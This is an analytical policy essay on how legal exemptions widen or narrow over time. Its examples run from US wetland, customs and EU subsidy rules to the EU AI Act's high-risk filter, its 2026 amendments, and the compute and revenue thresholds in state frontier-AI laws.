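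Temporary tax exemptions have a similar record. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that legislators may prefer temporary tax breaks because lobbyists have to keep asking for extensions. On that view, an expiry date costs the beneficiaries some money but does not lead to a careful review.

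Legislators sometimes let a provision lapse. In 2001 Canada gave its police the power to hold terrorism suspects briefly without charge and to make witnesses testify, but only for five years unless Parliament agreed to an extension. In 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending the powers, though Parliament restored them in 2013. Opposition parties held a majority in 2007 and had a clear reason to object. An exemption for small wetland projects would seldom attract that much attention.

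An expiry date is probably most effective when those seeking renewal must prove their case again and independent staff check the proof. Otherwise, it mainly gives opponents a date to organize around, which helps only if the exemption has opponents. There seem to be no studies comparing safety exemptions with and without expiry dates.

### A recapture clause for farmland

In 1977 Congress also exempted normal farming, ranching and forestry from wetland permits, in section 404(f) of the Clean Water Act. Without the exemption, a farmer might have needed a federal permit to plow a wet field. But Congress worried that people would use it to turn swamps into new cropland, so it added a recapture clause. Someone who puts fill into protected waters still needs a permit if the purpose is to bring the area into a use "to which it was not previously subject" and the work may also impair the water's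 flow or reduce its extent.

The clause has worked in court. In 1993 a developer, Angelo Tsakopoulos, bought an 8,400-acre ranch in California and set out to turn parts of it into vineyards and orchards. A layer of dense clay under the ranch kept water at the surface and fed its wetlands. Workers broke up the clay by dragging metal prongs several feet long through the soil, so that vine and tree roots could grow down. In Borden Ranch Partnership v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2001), the Ninth Circuit agreed that this looked like plowing, but ruled that the clause applied because grazing land was becoming orchards and vineyards. The trial judge had counted 358 violations and offered a choice between a $1.5 million penalty and a $500,000 penalty with four acres of restoration. The appeals court threw out ten violations because they involved an isolated pool of the kind the Supreme Court had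 just excluded from the act. The Supreme Court later split four to four, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

This clause applies as soon as the facts fit, without a formal agency finding, unlike the clause that lets FDA bring exempted medical software back under regulation. It also depends on what the owner is trying to do, so an owner can't avoid it by splitting the work into small pieces.

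The farming exemption can be hard on owners who believe they are just farming. In 2012 a California nursery company, Duarte, tilled a 450-acre property to plant wheat, which had not been grown there since 1988. A federal judge ruled that the exemption covers only established farming, and in 2017 the company settled for $1.1 million. A rule that counted any past farming would exempt a lot of land that has long since gone back to wetland. Still, the case outraged farm groups, and it does seem odd that resting a field for long enough can make plowing it illegal.

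Enforcement depends on someone seeing the tractors, since farmers don't have to report work that they believe is exempt.

### The US customs threshold

Customs law has a size cap that Congress has raised and that now applies to a different pattern of trade. Since 1938 the government has let low-value imports in duty-free, because officials were, as one put it, "spending a dollar to collect 50 cents." The cap applies to what one person imports in one day. The Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025) compares the cap with inflation.

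| Year of the law | Threshold | Original $1 adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | $1 | $1.00 |
| 1978 | $5 | $4.63 |
| 1993 | $200 | $10.25 |
| 2015 (in force 2016) | $800 | $16.81 |

The 1978 increase nearly corrected for inflation, but the two later ones went far beyond it. By 2015 the purpose had changed too, and Congress said that a higher threshold would help businesses and consumers.

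Congress had heard the objections in the early 1950s, when the Treasury asked it to raise the threshold to as much as $10. American manufacturers and shopkeepers warned that foreign mail-order firms would ship straight to customers, and plant nurseries warned that inspectors could not check so many parcels for pests. The Treasury replied that $10 would only be a ceiling, so officials could lower the exemption if a mail-order trade developed. Congress left the threshold at $1.

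Until 1993, officials were allowed to exempt goods worth up to a set amount. Congress then changed that maximum to a minimum, which the Congressional Research Service reads as requiring officials to exempt goods worth up to at least $200. The customs agency disagrees and says the exemption was always optional. Officials kept a power to make exceptions in order to protect revenue or stop illegal imports.

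Then, as online shopping grew, the number of exempt parcels rose from 139 million in 2015 to more than 1.36 billion in fiscal 2024, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026). The agency partly blames the $800 threshold, which probably mattered less than it seems. The average exempt parcel in fiscal 2023 was worth $54, so at most 27% of the parcels can have been worth more than $200 (54 / 200 = 0.27), and at least 73% would have qualified under the old $200 threshold. Most of the growth was drift, as shoppers bought from foreign websites and, from 2018, new tariffs on Chinese goods made the exemption more valuable.

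The agency also had to do most of the checking. An importer could often claim the exemption with just a shipping document, which might not identify the sender, the final recipient or even the contents. An officer then had to decide whether to release each parcel. When officials do the checking, a tenfold increase in claims means either ten times the work or much less scrutiny per claim.

Since 1953 the law has denied the exemption to a single order split into several shipments. But a firm can legally import any quantity of goods under the exemption by sending each customer's order separately, as long as each parcel stays under the threshold. Detroit Axle, which sells Chinese-made car parts, shipped them from a warehouse in Juárez, Mexico, to individual American buyers in parcels that fit under $800, according to TaxProf Blog's *CIT Upholds Trump’s Suspension of the De Minimis Tariff Exemption*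 (2026).

President Trump suspended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for other countries in August, citing fentanyl smuggling among other reasons. Congress repealed the exemption for commercial shipments from July 1, 2027. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had relied on does not authorize tariffs. The suspension stayed in force, and in June the customs agency wrote it into its regulations. Detroit Axle sued, but in August the Court of International Trade upheld the suspension, partly because the customs law calls the exemption a "privilege" and the emergency law lets the president block the exercise of privileges. A firm that ships a $50 parcel to the United States therefore owes duty on it now and will still owe it after the repeal.

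The number of low-value parcels fell from 1.3 billion in 2024 to 942.5 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's E-Commerce Exports and U.S. De Minimis Policies* (2026). From May through December 2025, the government collected just over $1 billion on 246 million shipments, about $4 each. Whether that meets the 1938 test depends on how much it cost to collect.

### Europe's cap on small subsidies

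The European Union forbids member states to subsidize firms in ways that distort competition, and a government normally has to notify the European Commission before it pays a subsidy. Small subsidies are exempt if one firm's total from one country over any three years stays below a ceiling.

| Year of the rules | General ceiling over three years |
|---|---|
| 2001 | €100,000 |
| 2006 | €200,000 |
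| 2013 | €200,000 |
| 2023 | €300,000 |

Each set of rules expires after about seven years, which gives the Commission a regular chance to lower the ceiling, but it never has. The European Commission (2006) said its experience showed that aid of up to €200,000 does not affect trade between member states or threaten competition. Five years earlier, it had set the ceiling at €100,000. Part of the increase allowed for inflation and economic growth, according to EU Monitor, but prices had not come close to doubling. By contrast, the 2023 increase, which the European Commission (2023) justified by past and expected inflation, did little more than restore the ceiling's real value in 2006.

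In 2013 the Commission kept the general ceiling on *de minimis* aid unchanged. Lexxion's *The New Rules on De minimis Aid for 2014-2020* had expected an increase to about €250,000 but welcomed the decision, on the grounds that some authorities gave out this kind of aid too readily. The separate ceiling for farmers, however, doubled from €7,500 to €15,000 that year. In December 2024 it doubled again, from €25,000 to €50,000, according to Agence Europe's *de minimis aid ceiling for agriculture raised from €25,000 to €50,000*. The farm ceiling therefore rose nearly sevenfold in eleven years, far more than inflation.

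The three-year total is still a much better cap than the American daily limit. A US shopper could import $800 worth of goods every day, or $292,000 a year. A European firm that gets €300,000 in January has to wait three years for more. Its government can't get around the cap by splitting up the payments, and the rules count linked companies as one firm. The general cap limits each firm but not the whole program, so a country could give 10,000 firms €300,000 each, a total of €3 billion.

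A limit on a combined total also depends on someone adding up that total. Until the end of 2025, Belgian authorities could rely on a firm's signed statement that it was under the ceiling, according to Chambers' *New EU de minimis registration obligation*. Since January 1, 2026, they have had to enter every general award in a central register. The register should make it easier to catch firms that misreported their totals, by accident or on purpose, but it is too early to know how many did.

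The Commission had already offered countries a higher ceiling for fishing companies in return for keeping a central register. The ceiling is €30,000 without a register and up to €40,000 with one, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts new rules for agriculture, forestry and fishery and aquaculture sectors*. This is a sensible trade, because the exemption grows only where officials can see how people are using it.

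Under the wetland permit rules, an owner who has to notify the Army Corps of Engineers can usually start building if 45 days pass without an answer. But an owner who wants to exceed a limit that the Corps can waive has to wait for an engineer's written finding that the harm will be minimal. So if the office is too busy to respond, ordinary projects can usually go ahead, but the limits still apply.

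### Indexing and compulsory review

Indexing would have kept the customs threshold at about $22 in 2023, but its effect depends on the index used. Companies that plan a merger have to notify federal antitrust officials unless the deal is small. In 2000 Congress set the main threshold at $50 million and tied it to gross national product, with yearly adjustments starting in 2005. It reached $126.4 million in 2025. If Congress had tied it to consumer prices, it would have been about $85 million. GNP grows with output as well as prices, so the exemption has widened in real terms every few years without a vote. That is reasonable if a merger's danger depends on its size relative to the economy, but it would make less sense for a threshold based on how much money a household can afford to lose.

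Compulsory reviews differ in whether officials must act on what they find. The SEC only had to review its definition of accredited investors, and it did so three times without changing the dollar thresholds. When EPA rechecked its old pesticide limits under the 1996 law, it had to test each one against a new legal standard and change or revoke any that failed. It had finished more than 99% of these reviews by the August 2006 deadline.

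### The exemptions nobody studies

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because people write about an exemption when something goes wrong or when it grows enough to draw complaints. A limit that holds for forty years without a lawsuit leaves almost no written record. Suppose there are 1,000 exemptions, of which 50 have widened a lot and 950 have barely changed. If researchers hear about 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, 80% of the exemptions they know about will have widened a lot, although the true figure is 5%.

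The same bias affects the question of why exemptions narrow. Disasters prompted some of the best-known cases, such as the rules for compounding pharmacies after the meningitis outbreak and for offshore drilling after the Macondo spill. But research on stock sales led to the tighter rules for executives' trading plans, a lawsuit ended the exemption for ships' discharges, and the wetland limits came down after years of complaints. A built-in limit was the main cause in only a few cases, including the farming exemption and the permission to copy weight-loss drugs, which ended when FDA found that the shortage was over.

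On this evidence, narrowing an exemption usually takes someone who is harmed or offended and keeps pushing. A device such as an expiry date makes that person's job easier, but neither disasters nor design explains most narrowing. This conclusion is tentative, because disasters get more press than quiet amendments and the tally may overstate the share due to disasters.

To avoid selecting exemptions by their outcomes, researchers could list every exemption in the federal regulations of, say, 1990, draw a random sample, and follow each one to the present, including those that agencies later repealed. For each, they would record changes in the text, the real value of any threshold, how often people used the exemption, and what prompted each change. If 10% of exemptions without an expiry date narrowed and 20% of those with one did, about 200 of each kind would usually be enough to detect the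 difference.

It would be harder to show that the expiry dates caused the difference. Legislators tend to attach them to exemptions they already distrust, which might have narrowed anyway. A cleaner test would compare states that adopted the same exemption in the same years, some with an expiry date and some without. Even then, researchers could measure changes in an exemption's wording much more easily than changes in risk-weighted coverage, because most agencies keep few records of what exempt people do.

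## How have the exemptions in the EU AI Act already changed?

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its heaviest duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed those duties and rewrote several of the Act's exemptions. EU legislators changed these exemptions before any company had to meet the duties, whereas in most of the American cases officials had years of experience with an exemption before they changed it.

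### The high-risk class

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as rating citizens on their social behavior, and imposes few or no duties on most others. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

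The Act's high-risk category includes AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU law requires an outside body to check before sale. It also includes AI that is itself such a product.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or rates people who want a loan.

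Whether a use is on the list can depend on small details. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a money-laundering detector does not count as law enforcement if an accounting firm runs it to meet its own legal obligations. It could count if the firm ran it for the police.

### Exemptions for defense, research and open source

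The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the one in the Bolzano airport case, which covered projects that mainly served defense. It works much like a recapture clause, since an army's face-recognition system comes under the Act if the army lends it to the police. But this works only if someone finds out about the loan, and governments rarely publish lists of their security software.

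The research exemption covers AI developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A separate provision exempts research and testing on any system before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

The exemption for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, does not cover high-risk systems, banned uses or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. A company that releases a free, open-source tool for ranking job applicants has the same duties as one that charges for it. A separate exemption relieves developers of open-source general-purpose models of some paperwork, but it excludes the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by computing power.

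### The filter

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every listed use as high-risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added an exemption in Article 6(3), usually called the filter, so that minor office tools would not count as high-risk. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines.

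| Condition: the system is meant to... | Example that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improve the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking old benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing new decisions based on the patterns |
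| Prepare for an assessment | Finding the laws and guidance that apply to a case | Recommending how to decide the case |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to look for hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. This use could meet the third condition, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk. Many of the listed uses consist of judging people, so the profiling exception probably limits the filter more than the wording of the four conditions does.

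The filter has no extraordinary-circumstances check. Once a system meets a condition, the provider does not have to assess separately how much harm it could do, and the European Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain". Suppose a program that files immigration documents into folders misfiles 0.5% of cases. It would misfile one case in an office with 200 and 10,000 in a national system with 2 million, although the task is equally procedural in both.

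The Commission partly makes up for this by reading the conditions narrowly. It reasons, as EU judges usually do, that the filter is an exception to rules that protect people. A provider cannot leave the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. In US law, by contrast, a doctor's ability to check the advice of medical software is the main reason for exempting it. A provider also cannot do so by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission treats them as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about someone.

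The European Commission also warns providers that they can't avoid the high-risk class by forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service while promoting them in advertisements. A provider of a general-purpose system has to exclude such uses consistently, or the Commission will assume they are part of the system's purpose. Even an ordinary office assistant could be classed as high-risk because its maker never ruled out use in hiring in the documents.

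The fourth condition may be the hardest to keep narrow. Legislators had in mind tasks like indexing, searching and translating, but a language model can now condense a 300-page benefits file into one page. The summary contains no score or recommendation, but the model selects what to include, and a busy official may never open the file. If providers treat such summaries as preparation, the exemption will widen through drift. The draft guidelines give officials some grounds to object, since they deny the exemption to a visa tool that hides documents or labels them as more or less useful.

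All of this is tentative. The Act required the European Commission to publish its guidelines by February 2, 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on May 19. The draft is open to comments until July 23, ahead of formal adoption, according to the Commission's help desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission could also loosen its interpretation later without a vote, as the dam office did when it redefined "farm".

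### Who decides, and on what evidence

The provider judges whether its own system qualifies for the filter. It must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. American food companies also judge their own ingredients, but they do not have to tell anyone.

The Commission can change the four conditions without a new law. It may add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some of the listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if there is the same kind of evidence that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the Act's overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council each have three months to veto a change, and can extend that period by three months.

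Few of the American exemptions have rules this good. On paper, the EU rules favor safety because they only allow loosening but require tightening once the evidence exists. In practice, the evidence may favor loosening. A company that wants a new condition for exemption can supply records showing that its product is harmless, while evidence of harm has to come from someone who knows that an exempt system is in use. Providers must monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents, but this duty does not cover exempt systems.

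### The changes of July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many of the provisions surrounding the Act's four conditions but left the conditions unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses begin | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products begin | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
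| "Safety component" | A part that fulfills a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | The same, but only a part meant to prevent or reduce risks has a "safety function" |
| Lighter paperwork and lower fines | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps as well |
| AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements still to come |
| AI in products with overlapping rules | Both sets of duties apply | The Commission can limit the Act's duties |
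| Systems already on the market | Exempt until a significant change in design | The same, with a later cutoff that also covers new copies of an old model |

The largest change is the delay, which exempts every listed system from the high-risk duties for 16 months and every product-based system for 12. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The law presumes that a company that follows the standards has met the corresponding duties. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

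This is a fair reason for a delay, but it could also justify another one. Most of the standards were still in development in October 2026, with about 14 months left. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around, and told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. But the CFTC also had a fixed date for lowering its swap-dealer threshold, and it never lowered it.

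### Old models under new rules

The delay also widens an exemption that has no end date for most private companies. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin is grandfathered, meaning it is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. If companies launch 30 high-risk systems a month for the listed uses, the 16-month delay would exempt another 480. If companies then significantly redesign a quarter of the remaining exempt systems each year, about 150 of the 480 would still be exempt four years later (480 × 0.75^4 ≈ 152).

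The European Parliament and Council also explained what "on the market" means. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit before the cutoff, it can keep selling new units of the same type and model, without extra duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same. EU product law normally counts each unit separately, so a unit sold after the cutoff would have had to comply. The explanation is in the regulation's preamble, which guides judges but does not bind them.

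The exemption reasonably spares companies that make physical products from redesigning a production line halfway through a product's life. Its effect on software is harder to predict. Most providers update their software often, and a significant update ends the exemption, which gives them a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor, as the owners of old American power plants did with their repairs. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could stay in use for years with known flaws because fixing them properly would bring it under the Act.

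Legislators kept one firm limit, which requires systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030, regardless of their age. A company's hiring software, for example, has no such deadline.

### Safety components and machinery

The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of "safety component" because they thought the old one was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A system used only for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts. For example, software that assigns lift cars to floors to shorten waiting times would not be a safety component, even though the lift itself has to pass a safety check.

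However, the legislators added a recapture clause. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose, so the lift software would remain high-risk if it could also send a car past the top floor. The clause depends on what happens when the system fails, which is harder to manipulate than a provider's description of the system's purpose. The narrower definition will therefore probably exempt few dangerous systems, provided that companies assess failures honestly.

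A product's need for an outside check also no longer makes its AI high-risk if the check is solely for something other than health and safety, such as radio interference. This looks like a plain correction, because testing whether a speaker disturbs nearby radios has nothing to do with whether its AI could hurt anyone.

Machinery is a less certain case. The Act used to apply directly to high-risk AI in products under twelve EU product laws, including the machinery law. Machinery makers would have had to follow both the Act and their own safety law, so legislators moved machinery into the group of products, including cars and aircraft, whose AI is regulated through the sector's own law. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the Act's main duties, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

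If the Commission meets that date, workers near an AI-controlled press should be about as safe as before, and the manufacturer will have one rulebook. If it is late, high-risk AI in machinery could go without equivalent duties for a while. A delay is a real possibility, since the Commission missed its own deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems.

For the other eleven laws, legislators gave the Commission a new power to limit particular duties under the Act, and told it to specify the cases by August 2, 2027. It may do so only where the product's own law gives equal or better protection, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. For example, a medical device maker that already runs a risk-management system under device law should not need a second one. But device law may require thorough checks on patients' safety and much less checking of whether the AI works equally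 well for different ethnic groups. The Commission will have to compare the laws duty by duty, because the text allows a limit only "to the extent that" the protection matches.

### Relief for medium-sized firms

The Act already had lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees. The amendment extends several of these rules to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and also meet a financial limit. These firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation. For most violations, their maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is *lower*, while larger firms face whichever is higher. The maximum fine for such a violation by a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore falls from €15 million to €3 million.

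Legislators reasoned that a growing firm should not suddenly face the same burden as a very large one. That is a good argument for increasing obligations gradually with size, but raising the threshold from 250 to 750 employees only moves the sudden jump. Raising a threshold is also the easiest kind of change to repeat, because firms just above the new one can make the same argument.

This change has probably done little harm so far, because a mid-cap's high-risk system must still meet the same substantive requirements. The relief also does not cover fines for banned uses. But headcount is a poor guide to how much harm software can do, since a firm with 300 employees could sell a program that screens millions of job applicants.

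The amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that produce sexual material depicting children, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. A provider can violate it without intending to make such material if the outcome is foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate.

### The dispute over registration

The dispute over the registration database is the best test of how the Act's exemptions will develop. The original Act required a provider that used the filter to register its system and give the system's name, its purpose, the condition it met and a short summary of why.

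In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration. It argued that the systems were by definition not high-risk, so registering them was a disproportionate burden. It added that providers would still have to write an assessment and show it to authorities on request. But an authority can request an assessment only if it knows the system exists.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee privacy law in the EU, objected in a joint opinion on January 20, 2026. They warned that without registration, providers would be less accountable and would have an incentive to claim the exemption when they did not qualify for it. Digital-rights groups also objected.

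Parliament and the Council kept the registration but shortened the entry by deleting the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. They called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and the shorter version more proportionate.

| What an outsider can learn from the entry | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final text |
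|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists, and who provides it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its intended purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which condition the provider relies on | Yes | No | Yes |
| Why the provider thinks it meets the condition | Short summary | No | No |
| In which countries it is available | Yes | No | No |

The final text keeps most of what mattered. A journalist could search for hiring tools, find one whose provider claims that it only prepares for an assessment, and compare that claim with the company's advertisements. The deleted summary would have helped, and dropping it probably saves companies little work, since they have to write the full assessment anyway. But many summaries might have been boilerplate copied from the Act. Without the list of countries, a national authority may find it harder to learn which exempt systems are on sale in its market.

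Even before the amendment, the Act placed systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a part of the database that the public cannot see. There are reasons to keep some police methods secret, but outsiders will have no way to notice when an agency or its supplier applies the filter too broadly in areas where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom.

The privacy authorities read the proposal about database entries, which few of the people whom an AI system might wrongly reject would have done. The Commission has to consult these authorities when a proposal affects personal data, and they have their own staff and expertise. Their opinion was not binding, and it is hard to know how much it influenced legislators, but the result is some evidence that an independent body with a right to comment can help keep a limit in place. The database should provide a useful check after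 December 2027, when the classification rules begin to apply, by showing how many providers use the filter.

### Ways around the Act

Companies may also widen the exemptions by rearranging their business. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies the kinds of avoision that the Act might encourage. A company could try to stay outside the Act's scope, fit one of its exemptions, or avoid a category with heavier duties.

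To claim an exemption, a company might call its diagnostic software a research project while dozens of clinics relied on it for daily work. The words "sole purpose" should prevent this, but only if an authority checks how the clinics use the software. Another company might try to avoid the high-risk category by saying that its program merely "organizes" job applications, which sounds like a preparatory task. If the program puts the strongest applicants at the top and recruiters read only the first twenty, it is in effect making the decision. The draft guidelines would disqualify the program because it ranks applicants, and the ranking would probably count as profiling too.

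The taxonomy is largely hypothetical. The high-risk duties have not begun, so companies have had little reason to dodge them, and nobody has measured how often they will. Researchers could look for signs of avoision by comparing similar cases, as they did with executives' trading plans. For example, they could use the EU database to examine why one provider registered its hiring tool as high-risk while the provider of a similar tool used the filter. Differences between the products will sometimes justify this, but if half the providers claim that their tools perform only preparatory tasks, many of those claims are probably wrong.

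### Is the research exemption too narrow?

Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that the Act's research exemption is too narrow because of the words "sole purpose". A university hospital might build a program that predicts infections, study it for a year and then want to keep using it on patients. A laboratory may work with a company that hopes to sell the result. In both cases it can be hard to say when research stops being the sole purpose, especially for a small group with no compliance department.

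The complaint is weaker for laboratory work because the separate exemption for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market has no "sole purpose" condition. A commercial partner therefore does not bring that work under the Act. The complaint is stronger for real-world studies, which that exemption does not cover. For example, researchers studying whether an AI that grades essays treats immigrant children fairly can learn a limited amount from old essays, but a trial in classrooms may fall under the Act's rules for testing high-risk systems.

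Legislators responded partly by making such tests easier to run. The Act already let providers of listed systems test them in real-world conditions under a plan and with safeguards. The European Parliament and Council extended this option to AI in products such as medical devices and toys, and let member states set up similar schemes for products such as cars and aircraft.

A testing scheme seems better than loosening the research exemption itself. Changing "sole purpose" to "main purpose" would help the hospital, but it would also help the company with the diagnostic software and its dozens of clinics. A testing scheme helps researchers too, but officials can read the plan and participants know that they are part of a test.

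## Do the thresholds in frontier AI laws exempt more over time, or less?

The EU's high-risk rules depend mainly on how people use an AI system. Laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, depend on how much computing developers use to train them. Lawmakers measure this in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and exempt every model below a fixed threshold. Developers use more computing each year, so more models exceed the threshold. But training methods also improve, so developers can build increasingly capable models without reaching it.

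### Who is exempt in California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it amended in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, using the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model). They define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

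A developer below the compute threshold has no obligations under the law. A developer above it but below the revenue threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering matters such as the model's languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A large frontier developer, above both thresholds, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize its risk assessments.

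Under these laws, only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $400 million in revenue that failed to report an incident that killed someone would break the law but face no fine under it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and outside audits from 2028 |
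| Research exemption | None | Academic research at the state's colleges, and the Empire AI consortium | None |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| First yearly report that can recommend changes | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
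| Federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Any part of the law that they match |

The revenue threshold exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and train one of the world's strongest models before it sells anything. New York's original law would have covered that start-up because it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with the revenue threshold.

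Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Revenue is also easier to check than spending on computing. The amendment tightened the law in one respect by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to just over 50.

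None of the three laws adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation, so the laws will slowly cover smaller firms, as the fixed sales limit described earlier came to cover smaller workshops.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts colleges only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It exempts Empire AI, which runs a shared computing center for universities in the state, regardless of what Empire AI does. The college exemption probably helps nobody today, since a training run of 10^26 operations cost around $100 million in 2024, but the wording will matter more if computing gets much cheaper.

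All three laws also exclude from their definition of catastrophic risk any danger from lawful federal government activity, or from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion for available information is reasonable, since a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger. But it could widen through drift if people post a lot of technical material written by AI, because a court might treat the website hosting it as the source.

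### Models that stay inside the company

A developer has to publish its report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. It can use a model internally for a year without telling the public that the model exists.

Large frontier developers still have some duties for these models. Their frameworks must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and they must send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state. In California, the default is to send these every three months, but the developer can choose another reasonable interval (*California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). All three states keep the summaries confidential, which protects trade secrets and security but prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the assessments.

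Giving a model to an outsider for the "primary purpose" of development or evaluation does not count as deployment either. Without this exception, a company would have to publish a report before it could ask an independent laboratory to test an unfinished model. Illinois added "researching" to the permitted purposes. The exception is looser than the EU's, which requires research to be the "sole purpose", so a company might describe a large trial with customers as an evaluation.

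### The EU's lower lines

The EU sets its thresholds lower. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. The Commission's April 2025 draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, so the threshold rose tenfold before the duties began.

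The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission can also decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. This power works like an extraordinary-circumstances check, which the state laws lack. In California, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is exempt even if tests show that it can help someone build a biological weapon.

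Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit would be 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computing, so almost everyone who adapts a model is exempt.

### Bigger training runs and better methods

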